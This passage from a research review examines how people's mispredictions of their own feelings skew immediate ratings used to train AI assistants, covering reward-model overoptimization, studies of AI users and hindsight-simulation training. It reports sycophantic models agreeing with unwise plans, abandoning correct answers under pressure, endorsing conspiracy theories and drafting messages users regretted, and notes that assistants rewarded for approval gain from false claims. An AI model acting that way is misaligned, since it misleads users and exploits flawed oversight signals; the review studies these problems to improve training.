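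Frey and Stutzer cite an older estimate that about 60% of the benefit of a higher place in the income distribution fades over time. If a pay rise initially raises a person's satisfaction by 2 points and the extra commuting lowers it by 1, a person who ignores adaptation expects to be 1 point better off. Once 60% of the pay rise's benefit has faded, she is 0.2 points worse off. However, Frey and Stutzer had no record of what the commuters expected, so they inferred the misprediction from changes in satisfaction. Some commuters may have foreseen the outcome but found it too expensive to move.

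### Answers that involve a risk

Advice often involves a gamble. Suppose a user has an even chance of getting a pay rise if she asks for one. Success would feel 2 points better than not asking, and a refusal would feel 1.5 points worse, so asking is worth 0.25 points on average. If she expects both effects to be twice as large as they would be, asking still seems better than not asking. But if she expects a refusal to feel 2.5 points worse and is right about success, asking seems to be worth −0.25 points, and she will prefer an answer that tells her not to ask.

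*Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* includes an experiment with this kind of unequal error. Researchers gave 51 students $5 each and then tossed a coin to decide whether they won another $5 or lost $3. Those who lost felt better than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later, while those who won felt about as good as they had predicted. After the toss, most of the losers thought about the $2 they still had. In a separate test of the same bet, 16 of 21 people were unwilling to risk the $3.

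Other studies don't agree that people exaggerate bad outcomes more than good ones:

- In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, people proposed how to divide something and predicted how they would feel if the offer was accepted or rejected. They overestimated their feelings by 0.70 points for acceptance and 0.51 for rejection in the first study, and by 0.60 and 0.49 in the second.
- In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, people who unexpectedly failed in a negotiation had overpredicted their regret. Students who got better marks than they expected had overpredicted their rejoicing and slightly underpredicted their regret.
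- Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked 295 people how satisfied they would feel after a personal event four weeks away, such as a grandson's birthday or a dinner with a mother-in-law. On a 10-point scale, they underestimated their satisfaction by 0.29 after pleasant events and by 0.79 after unpleasant ones.

The last result combines both kinds of error. People were too pessimistic about every event by about 0.3 points, and about unpleasant events by a further half a point. Only the extra half point would affect a comparison between a pleasant event and an unpleasant one, because the 0.3 points apply to both. A user choosing between a pleasant weekend and an awkward family dinner would underrate the dinner relative to the weekend, though she would often still be right to prefer the weekend.

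People can also misjudge gambles when they exaggerate their future feelings about gains and losses equally. In *Models of Affective Decision Making* (Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues, 2016), 56 people won or lost sums between £0.20 and £12 and rated either how they expected to feel or how they felt. The forecasts were no more exaggerated for losses than for gains, but for both, the exaggeration grew with the sum. The strength of a feeling rose roughly with the sum to the power of 0.51 in forecasts, but only 0.43 in experience.

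This error can affect a choice between a certain sum and a risky one, but not between two certain sums, since people both expect more money to feel better and find that it does. With the average values that Charpentier and colleagues estimated, an even chance of £12 or nothing has a forecast value of 1.53, compared with 1.43 for a certain £2.70. The experienced values are 1.18 and 1.25, so the certain sum is better. The difference is small, and averages can misrepresent individuals, but the example suggests that users will overrate answers that offer a chance of something big. By the same arithmetic, they will be too willing to accept a small certain loss to avoid the chance of a large one.

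In a separate task, Charpentier and colleagues had the same participants choose between gambles and certain sums. When a gamble could bring either a gain or a loss, participants gave more weight to their feelings about the loss, although those feelings were no stronger. A user might therefore forecast both feelings correctly and still reject good advice because of how she weighs them. Her immediate judgment of the advice would then be wrong, and helping her forecast better would not correct it.

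### Can people tell which option will be better?

Researchers measure forecasting accuracy in two ways. Absolute accuracy is how close forecasts are to later reports, and relative accuracy is whether higher forecasts go with better experiences. A group can overestimate everything by two points and still have perfect relative accuracy.

Mathieu and Gosling's correlation of 0.28 measures relative accuracy. They obtained raw data on 1,074 people from 11 articles, using only studies in which the same person forecast a feeling and later reported it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, Gosling gives the example of an HIV clinic whose clients are generally less upset by a positive test than they expected. The clinic could still use their forecasts to identify who will be most upset and prepare those clients for the news.

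Some later studies found stronger correlations between forecast and actual feelings. In *Biased Affective Forecasting*, the correlation was 0.45 for positive feelings and 0.43 for negative ones. Christophe and Hansenne found 0.70, but they pooled pleasant and unpleasant events, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

Doré, Meksin and colleagues (2016), in *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001*, followed 202 Americans for ten years. For each additional point of negative feeling that people predicted on a 5-point scale, their actual feelings were on average 0.61 points stronger for one-year forecasts, 0.68 for two-year forecasts and 0.84 for seven-year forecasts. People also predicted fairly well whether sadness, fear or anger would be relatively strong for them. But the attacks had already happened, so people could base their predictions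 partly on how they felt when they made them and how they remembered feeling earlier. A user who asks about a city where she has never lived has much less experience to base a prediction on.

All of these results compare different people. The clinic needs to know which client will be most upset, but a developer needs to know which of two answers will be better for the same person. Forecasts that are excellent for ranking people can be useless for choosing between answers, as an invented example with two users shows.

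| User | Forecast for staying | Forecast for moving | Later value of staying | Later value of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Gloomy | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

For each option, the forecasts correctly predict which user will be happier. Yet both users prefer to move, and both would be better off staying. The cheerful user is three points happier than the gloomy one under either option. That difference raises the correlation between forecast and actual happiness across people, but it cancels out when either user compares her own options.

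Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, measured the two kinds of relative accuracy separately. In their first study, 209 people predicted each evening for a week how they would feel the next day, then rated their feelings up to nine times during that day and once at the end. In the second, each morning for two weeks, 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to and predicted how it would make them feel. In the evening, they reported how it had made them feel. The table shows how much the reported feelings rose for each extra point in the forecast.

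| What people predicted | Compared with other people | Compared with their own average |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings during the next day | 0.79 to 0.93 | 0.25 to 0.31 |
| Feelings about an unpleasant event that day | 0.27 to 0.34 | 0.48 to 0.61 |

The first row resembles the invented example. People who generally expected good days generally had them, but when someone expected tomorrow to be 10 points better than her usual day, it was only about 3 points better. For unpleasant events, comparisons between people understate how well each person predicted which of her own events would feel worse. A developer who looked only at comparisons between people would have judged the forecasts of days far too favourably and the forecasts of events too harshly.

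We can roughly convert the last column into how often someone would rank two things correctly. Allowing for how much each person's forecasts and reports varied, and assuming normal distributions, someone would pick the better of two days 58% to 60% of the time and the worse of two unpleasant events about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The errors in level were small by comparison, about 0.15 points on a 5-point scale for the events. So a person can be nearly right on average about how bad such events will feel and still often be wrong about which of two will feel worse.

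These figures are closer to what training needs, but they compare events on different days rather than alternatives in a single choice. Moeck and colleagues could compare Tuesday's dentist appointment with Thursday's meeting because people experienced both, but a person who moves never finds out how she would have felt had she stayed. Her options may also be more alike than a dentist appointment and a meeting, which would make them harder to rank, although she would probably think about them for longer.

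It also matters whether people make the same mistakes. Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, asked 73 people how much they would enjoy their meals over the next two weeks. The average forecast was within 1 point of the average rating on a 100-point scale, but 30 people overestimated their enjoyment and 43 underestimated it. The typical gap between a forecast and the rating of a single meal was 16 points, partly because one forecast can't account for variation between meals. Errors that differ this much from person to person largely average out across raters.

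### Choosing the highest-rated answer

Besides comparing two answers, training searches for answers that score well, and therefore also for answers whose scores are too high. The simplest method to analyse is best-of-$n$, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines as drawing $n$ answers from a model and returning the one with the highest score.

Suppose later value varies between answers with a variance of 1, and the shared forecasting error varies independently with a variance of 0.5. Both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, so raters are right on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for the later value to expect from an answer with a given rating, which here becomes

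$$E[V \mid R] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(b)}\,R = \frac{1}{1.5}\,R = \frac{2}{3}R.$$

If an answer's rating is 3 points above average, we should expect its later value to be 2 points above average and the remaining point to be error. This can happen even if nobody favours bad answers. A high rating can come from high value or from an error in the answer's favour, and the highest ratings usually come from some of both.

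The size of the error depends on how many answers compete. The best of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The ratings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.5}$, or 1.22, so the winner's rating averages 2.16 points above the mean.

| Answers drawn | Winner's rating above average | Real value | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
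| 16 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 |

The error is a third of the advantage in every row, but it grows from 0.23 points to 1.02. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same overstatement in general form and identifies it as the optimizer's curse from decision theory. The growth is slow because, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes, the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws approaches $\sqrt{2\log n}$. The training formula used for the stay-or-move example divides its gains in the same proportion. Under these assumptions, it raises average later value by $1/\beta$ and average error by $0.5/\beta$, so a weaker penalty increases both.

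A reward model can look accurate and still have this problem. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses similar assumptions to relate a reward model's accuracy on pairs to the loss after optimization. With the variances above, the ratings would put the better of two random answers first about 80% of the time. If the answers were closer in later value, with a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, error would make up 83% of the winner's advantage. Answers that suggest different sensible careers or pleasant neighbourhoods could easily be this close.

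Moeck and colleagues' slopes for people's own days and events are estimates of the same fraction. Between 25% and 61% of an expected advantage materialized, so the two thirds assumed here looks high for an individual's forecast. But the slopes also include random mistakes, many of which would average out across raters. The errors that raters share matter for a reward model, and neither study was designed to isolate them.

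In this simple model, the user still gains from optimization because later value rises along with the error. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true score eventually fell as the assistant was pushed to score higher on an imperfect reward model. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot produce that pattern. It could arise, for example, if an assistant discovers a rare kind of answer with an unusually large error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that the chance of finding such an answer by selection depends on how common it is and how many answers are drawn. If one answer in a thousand presents a move as the start of a new life, the chance of drawing at least one is 1.6% in 16 draws and 63% in 1,000.

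Developers also select when they decide which updates to launch. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a harmful change measured with noise whose standard deviation equals the size of the harm. The change looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement overstates its effect by about one and a half times the harm on average. A larger test would reduce this noise but would not remove a forecasting error that the test users shared.

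### Which answers each error would favour

The table combines these calculations with the biases described earlier. The last column is a prediction about ratings of advice. It applies when the answers' later values are close enough that the forecasting error determines which one is rated higher.

| Error | Order stays the same if | Answers it would otherwise favour |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating how long feelings last | Expected benefits stay in proportion to real ones | Intense pleasures that fade, such as a new television, over mild ones that last |
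| Immune neglect | Both answers carry the same risk of disappointment | Cautious advice, and advice that keeps options open |
| Focusing illusion | Both answers change the conspicuous feature equally | Advice with one striking benefit, such as sunshine or a higher salary |
| Distinction bias | The exaggerated difference has no rival consideration to outweigh | More of something countable, such as floor area, at the expense of daily comfort |
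| Projection bias | The user's present state affects both answers equally | Whatever suits her present state: leaving while angry, or an ambitious timetable while fresh |

Forecasting errors can favour opposite answers to the same question. The focusing illusion would favour moving to a sunny city, while immune neglect would favour staying, because the user overestimates how long she would be unhappy if the move went badly. An assistant trained on immediate approval could therefore encourage too much risk on some questions and too little on others, depending on which error is larger.

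Two errors can also cancel out. In the stay-or-move example, doubling and sunshine brought the ratings to 7.0 for staying and 7.6 for moving. Suppose the woman also exaggerates how homesick she will be, which lowers her rating for moving by 0.7 points to 6.9. She now correctly prefers to stay. If the assistant then truthfully tells her that homesickness usually passes sooner than people expect, it corrects one of her mistakes but leads her to choose the worse option.

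## What studies of AI users show about approval and later outcomes

Nearly all the forecasting errors described so far come from people who were not talking to an AI. Several research groups have since compared how people feel right after a conversation with an AI assistant with a later measure, in a few cases taken after a month of use. If affective forecasting errors distort immediate approval, the two measures should differ, but they can also differ for other reasons.

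Suppose the woman with the job offer liked the assistant's answer in March but thinks less of it in June. She may have been wrong about the firm, which is a factual error, or about how life in the new city would feel, which is affective misprediction. She may have tired of the assistant's chatty manner after sixty conversations, which is habituation and doesn't make her March rating inaccurate when she gave it. Or the conversations may have changed what she wants, so she now judges the same answer by a different standard. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to know what she expected, how she rated the answer at the time, and how she rated it after living with the result.

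### Advice that people followed

The trial closest to the job-offer example comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk for 20 minutes to a 2024 version of GPT-4o, older than the update OpenAI withdrew. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth talked about hobbies. Across the eight groups, the researchers varied how much the model's instructions emphasized safety, how specific the model was told to be, and how much information it was given about the participant. Everyone filled in ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety and sleep before the conversation, straight after it, and again two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the last round. The researchers combined the answers into one well-being score.

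At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People were about as willing to follow advice that was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming as they were to follow other advice. More than 60% followed the advice even when the stakes were high.

People who had discussed a problem were no better off than those who had talked about hobbies. Straight after the conversation, their well-being score was 0.09 lower than the hobby group's (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up it was 0.02 lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

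Personal advice left people in a worse mood than small talk at first, but the gap closed as the lift from talking about hobbies wore off. This differs from early pleasure followed by regret. A developer who trained an assistant to leave users in the best possible mood would have taught it to steer them away from personal problems and toward their hobbies. Measuring mood a few weeks later would have avoided that particular error. However, mood is a different measure from approval, since a user can be glad of a conversation that left her sombre.

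Luettgau and colleagues also asked something close to a hindsight rating: "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not, with a difference of 1.00 for personal advice and 0.98 for hobby tips. A company that asked only users of its personal advice would not learn that hobby tips get nearly the same result. In both groups, those who followed the advice also gained more on the well-being score, but people who act on suggestions may already have been more ready to change their lives.

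Participants' stated intentions to follow the advice predicted fairly well whether they did. The participants did not predict how they would feel afterwards, so the trial can't show whether they were disappointed. Even good advice may barely change a score that covers a person's whole life, so the null result doesn't mean that the advice was worthless. The comparison group also spent 20 minutes with a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how either group would have fared without one.

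The one difference between kinds of advice appeared when the model had information about the participant. More people then followed its advice (77.7% against 73.6%), and their well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. Detecting such a tiny effect took nearly a thousand people in each group, which gives an idea of how many users a developer would need for each comparison based on general well-being.

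### Charm that wears off

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied how an assistant's appeal changes when people talk to it every weekday for a month. They altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed experiences of its own and expressed interest in the user, while the least was formal and distant. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes a day and rated every conversation from 0 to 100.

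On the first day, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session as people got used to them, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers usually train on, overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour.

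They are right about the size of the lead, but the warm versions were still ahead after a month. If both trends had stayed linear, the cold versions would have caught up about eleven sessions later, though habituation may well slow down before then. An exaggerated lead can still distort decisions when warmth competes with another quality. A developer might accept a slightly less accurate assistant in exchange for 11 points of engagement but not for 4.

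Users rated the warm and cold versions almost equally helpful throughout the month, so a developer who had asked only about helpfulness would have seen no early enthusiasm for warmth that needed correcting. Helpfulness ratings did fall by 0.28 points a session among people who discussed emotional topics, and over the month they averaged 4.3 points lower than among people who discussed politics.

Participants also reported their mood before and after each conversation. The warm versions left them feeling about 2.5 points more positive than the cold ones, but this benefit shrank with repetition. After four weeks, the warm versions had made no discernible difference to emotional or social health. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

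Habituation explains the falling ratings best. Participants rated each conversation just after it ended, so they had nothing to predict. The pleasantness of the exchange ($e$ in the earlier notation) declined. This becomes a forecasting error only when someone treats the first day's rating as a prediction of the twentieth day's, as a developer does by training on first impressions, or a user does by buying a year's subscription after one enjoyable evening.

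What participants wanted also changed over the month. Their sadness when conversations ended grew by about 1.9 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. Those who had used a warm version finished the study 5.8 points keener on AI companionship than those who had used a cold one. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. If a company asked such users in the fourth week whether to keep the warm assistant, many might say yes, but that would be poor evidence that they enjoyed it or that it did them good.

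In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from an assistant on five consecutive days. Some used an assistant that had access to their earlier conversations, some used one that had access to their survey answers, and some used one that had no information about them. How competent, useful and close to them the assistant seemed changed mainly with repeated use and much less with personalization. So a researcher who compares first and later ratings from the same users needs a second group who first use the assistant on the later date. The study's measure of regret concerned having told the AI personal things, not its advice.

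### Agreement now, friends later

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which higher ratings and a worse outcome occurred together. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks about something unwise they were doing or considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because uncritical agreement could harm the user.

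After each session, users of the sycophantic version felt more understood than users of the other two. They also found the conversation more helpful, felt better and were more inclined to act on the advice. Yet over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group was, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. They spent as much time with others as before.

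The drop is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The researchers had named four primary outcomes in advance, and only one differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. People's usual preference for taking a personal problem to friends and family rather than the AI was weaker by 0.37 points. The groups did not differ reliably in how understood they felt by other people, in intellectual humility or in how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. The type of AI also did not affect their emotional well-being.

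Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to participants comparing other people with the AI. People in the neutral group felt understood by other humans 0.56 points more than by the AI, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. Friends had not become less understanding, but they stood out less beside the AI. If that is the cause, the harm came from a changed standard and need not involve affective misprediction. Participants were asked about the conversation, and they could have rated it accurately even as they became less satisfied with their friendships. A hindsight rating might not catch this either, because someone who finds her sister tiresome a month later has little reason to connect that with a chatbot's advice.

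In a separate study, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have knowingly chosen a pleasant conversation. The researchers tracked social satisfaction in a different group of people, and nobody has shown that those who like the sycophantic version most are also the ones it harms.

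In another of their studies, 592 people had one conversation with a sycophantic or neutral AI, then predicted how a talk about the same problem would go with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood, and felt less need to have the talk at all. The study ended there, so we don't know whether their friends were easier to talk to than they expected.

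Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied how sycophancy affects an assistant's accuracy and users' approval of it. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions that made it objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with no such instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was still right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions. Participants gave the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47, and satisfaction was lowest with the objective version.

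These people gave lower ratings to an assistant that argued with them about matters of opinion, perhaps because of its tone. They never saw the wrong answers, so the study doesn't show that users prefer falsehood. Making the assistant more sycophantic than it already was did not increase approval. Another 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and their final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used. Neither study included a later rating or required users to predict their own feelings.

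### Thumbs-up, action and regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed thumbs-up ratings rather than questionnaires, which the trials used. It covered more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers used an AI classifier to identify exchanges that could disempower users, which they defined as leading users to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgments that aren't their own, or act against their own values. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's suspicion that her neighbours are spying on her, call her partner toxic, or write every message she sends to a man she is dating. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

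The classifier also looked for signs that the harm had happened. When users appeared to have taken on someone else's value judgment or acted against their own values, the share of thumbs-up ratings was far below average. A typical case was a user who sent a family member or former partner a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". But when users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them, approval stayed above average.

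The analysis compares different conversations, mostly with different people in them. Each conversation appears once, with one overall verdict, and the researchers did not follow users from one conversation to the next. The results therefore don't show that the same person approves, acts and then regrets it, although Anthropic comes close to that reading when it describes a gap between how users perceive these exchanges in the moment and how they experience them afterwards.

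Suppose 1,000 users send a message that the assistant wrote. Of these, 950 never mention it again, and 80% of them give a thumbs-up. The other 50 return to the conversation to complain, and 20% of them give a thumbs-up. These figures don't show whether all 50 liked the message before they sent it and later changed their minds, or whether some had doubts from the start. Sharma and colleagues quote one user remark, "I should have listened to my own intuition", which suggests that at least some users had doubts from the start.

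The low approval is also partly a result of how the classifier identified these cases. As Sharma and colleagues point out, its markers of distorted judgments and actions often include expressions of regret. A user who writes "you made me do stupid things" will seldom press thumbs-up. Users who acted on the advice and were content with it may have written nothing that the classifier could detect. So we can't tell from the data what fraction of approving users later change their minds, and the argument for hindsight depends on that fraction. The sample is also unusual because, as Anthropic acknowledges, people tend to rate conversations that were notably good or bad.

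It is also unclear from the regrets what went wrong. The sender may have wrongly predicted how the recipient would react, which is a factual error. She may not have foreseen how uncomfortable she would feel about using words that weren't her own. Or she may have sent a message while angry that she would not have sent the next morning, as projection bias predicts. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of potential disempowerment. People often have these conversations when they are upset, but the researchers had no record of anyone's mood.

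Users can correct a factual error in hindsight only if they learn the facts. Some of the users with false beliefs had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of a conspiracy theory that the assistant had endorsed. Their approval was still high after they had begun to live with the consequences, since most had not discovered that the theory was false.

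Users' high approval of such conversations does not necessarily make a trained assistant produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers and used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Picking from more answers did not much change the share of picks that were disempowering. The reward model did not show the strong preference for disempowering answers that users' thumbs ratings seemed to imply, but it did not steer the picks away from them either.

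### What people expected of an AI

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, recorded forecasts and experiences from the same people. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience, rated how much support they expected to get from sharing it with a chatbot or with a human stranger, and said which they would prefer. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of preference. Across two experiments, 944 people shared their experience and then rated their partner on the same questions as before.

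They had underestimated the AI's emotional support by 1.07 points. Both partners were less judgmental than people had feared, the AI by 0.52 points and the stranger by 1.23. People who chose a human and got one received 0.69 points less support than they had expected.

Since these errors differ between the two options, they could have led some people to choose the wrong one. They did not lead to the wrong choice for the roughly two thirds of participants who chose the AI. In that group, people who got the AI rated the conversation 0.7 to 1.2 points higher than people who got a stranger. But among participants who chose a human, those who got the AI were 0.52 points more satisfied than those who got a human. This is some evidence of a ranking error, and unlike most such evidence, it includes a record of the forecast. It is not strong evidence, because the difference in satisfaction was clear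 only when the researchers pooled the two experiments. The two groups also did not reliably differ in enjoyment, how much empathy they felt they had received, or how much they wanted to continue.

The error is also the opposite of the one that worries critics of immediate approval, because people expected too little of the AI. They had mispredicted the five-minute conversation itself, so a rating at the end of it was enough to reveal the error. These experiments did not test whether the conversation did participants any good in the following weeks.

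*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness (2024)* found a similar error. People felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion or watching a YouTube video than they had expected to. Their forecasts for talking to another person were about right.

In a further study, with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would discuss them with a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The share who would confide in an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned to personal topics, but hardly changed among those assigned to impersonal ones. Participants may have found an AI better company than they had expected, so that experience corrected their forecast. Or a month of confiding in it may have changed what they wanted from a confidant. Either would raise later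 approval, and a developer could not tell from a later rating alone which had happened.

At work, people seem to err the other way. *The efficiency-gain illusion (2026)* found that people overestimated how much time and effort AI would save on simple tasks. It compared one sample's predictions with the time and effort another sample actually spent, so it shows an average error but not which individuals made it.

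*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product (2026)* asked people how useful they expected a chatbot to be for three tasks, then asked the same people how useful it had been after they used it. Their evaluations reflected their expectations more than the chatbot's performance. Users' judgments can therefore still largely reflect their forecasts after they have tried something, so a later rating that agrees with an earlier one may not confirm it.

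*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, by Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), examines people's choices more than their feelings. Fifty people saw pairs of situations in which they had to write an email and chose the one in which they would rather have an AI write the draft. Across 750 choices, the effort of writing the email predicted their preferences fairly well, with a correlation of 0.60 by situation, while its urgency did not predict them at all. Yet when asked what mattered, people ranked urgency first. A rule based on their stated priorities predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted all factors equally and 61.3% for one based on their behaviour.

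Lai and colleagues overstate this when they call it a complete inversion, because the average ranks were close, at 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort. Nobody received a draft, so we can't tell whether people wanted help where it would have pleased them. They were mistaken about their reasons, like the students in the Korean dormitories.

### Rating the same conversation twice

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that comes closest to collecting hindsight ratings in ordinary life. After a user talks to a chatbot about something like shopping, travel or a job, the extension asks her to rate the conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. If it later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation in her email, it asks whether she would now rate the conversation differently.

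Over two weeks, eight participants rated 182 conversations and rated 71 of them a second time. Their ratings of trust and relevance changed the most, and most of the changes in trust were downward ($p = 0.045$). The study tested six qualities, so chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a quarter of the time if the tests were independent. The 71 second ratings also came from only eight people, so they carry less information than ratings from 71 different people would. The researchers call the findings exploratory.

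The participants' explanations are more useful than the numbers. They said they revised their ratings because they had checked other sources or reconsidered their options, not merely because time had passed. It sounds as if they were correcting factual errors. The timing would favour that result anyway, because a traveller gets her booking confirmation before she goes on holiday. When it arrives, she may already know that the hotel costs more than the chatbot said, but she can't yet know whether a week on the beach will bore her.

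Immediate approval and later outcomes can also agree. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup? (2026)*, people who had one session with a chatbot designed to help them rethink their beliefs about the breakup rated their willingness to recommend it at 7.92 out of 10, compared with 5.80 for a control group who only completed surveys. The session also reduced their distress, and the reduction lasted. Straight afterwards, 61.7% of the chatbot group reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of the control group. A week later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8% among those who replied. These are group averages, so they don't show that the people who liked the session most were the ones it helped.

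None of these studies reports all three measures from the same user: a forecast of feelings about an outcome, an immediate rating of an answer, and a later rating of the same answer. Liang and colleagues also collected hindsight ratings from people, but in a simulated shop, where a customer's mistakes are about facts. The table shows which of the three measures each of the main studies includes.

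| Study | Forecast of feelings | Immediate measure | Later measure | Most likely source of any difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | None | Well-being, ratings of the conversation | Well-being and whether the advice helped, after two to three weeks | A passing lift in mood from talk about hobbies |
| Kirk and colleagues | None | Appeal, helpfulness, mood | The same ratings of new conversations, and health after a month | Habituation, with some change in preferences |
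| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week trial | None | Ratings of each session | Satisfaction with social life | A changed standard for other people |
| Sharma and colleagues | None | One thumb for the whole conversation | None, apart from regret voiced in the same conversation | Unclear |
| Shi and colleagues, experiments | Support expected from each partner | Support received | None | Misprediction of the exchange itself |
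| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | None | Six ratings | The same six after a related event | Correction of facts |

A company could collect the missing data with two extra questions. When the woman with the job offer presses thumbs-up, it could ask how likely she thinks the job is to match its description, and how she expects to feel on an ordinary working day if it does and if it doesn't. Three months later, it would ask whether the job matched and how she feels. Suppose the job matches its description, and she rates her working days 6 out of 10 after predicting an 8 for that case. She was not misinformed about the job, so the two-point gap is an error in $\hat{u}$, unless she has come to want something else from her work. It could still be a level error that applies equally to staying in her current job. To find out, the company would have to randomly give similar users different answers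 and compare the errors between the groups.

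## Training on hindsight instead of immediate approval

Asking the woman with the job offer for a second rating means waiting three months, and many users would never reply. To avoid the wait, Liang and colleagues proposed having a language model make up a plausible outcome of the advice and showing it to the rater before they judge the answer. They released the method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in January 2025 and published it in the *Findings of ACL 2026* in July 2026.

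### How hindsight simulation works

Collecting one rating takes four steps:

1. A user talks to the assistant. For example, a customer asks which of three televisions has 8K resolution.
2. The user acts on the conversation, by buying one of the televisions or leaving the shop.
3. A world model, which is a language model with the job of predicting what happens next, produces the consequence. The customer might find that her new television doesn't have 8K resolution.
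4. An evaluator who knows both the conversation and the consequence rates the assistant, or says which of two assistants was better.

Training then proceeds as with any other ratings. The user and the evaluator can be people or language models. Ordinary training skips the third step, so the evaluator has to guess the consequence.

In the notation used earlier, let $y$ be the assistant's answer and $d$ what the user does after reading it. She then gives probability $q_y(o \mid d)$ to each outcome $o$, while the world model gives it probability $p(o \mid d)$. If $u(o)$ is what the outcome is worth to her, the two kinds of rating follow

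$$F(y) = \sum_o q_y(o \mid d)\,u(o), \qquad H(y) = \sum_o p(o \mid d)\,u(o).$$

Liang and colleagues call $F$ the foresight value and $H$ the hindsight value. An answer can raise $F$ by leading the user to a better decision or by making her more optimistic about whatever she decides. It can raise $H$ only through the decision, because the world model predicts the outcome without access to what the assistant said about the products. An assistant rewarded for $F$ therefore gains from a false claim that the user believes. If it is rewarded for $H$, a false claim that leads to a bad purchase lowers its reward by as much as the purchase harms her.

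One of their test conversations shows how large the difference can be. Televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) both have 8K resolution. B costs $1,010, and its resolution isn't specified. In their shop, buying nothing is worth 0 and buying an unsuitable item is worth −1. A suitable item is worth the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. The table assumes B has a 20% chance of being suitable, which is an invented figure.

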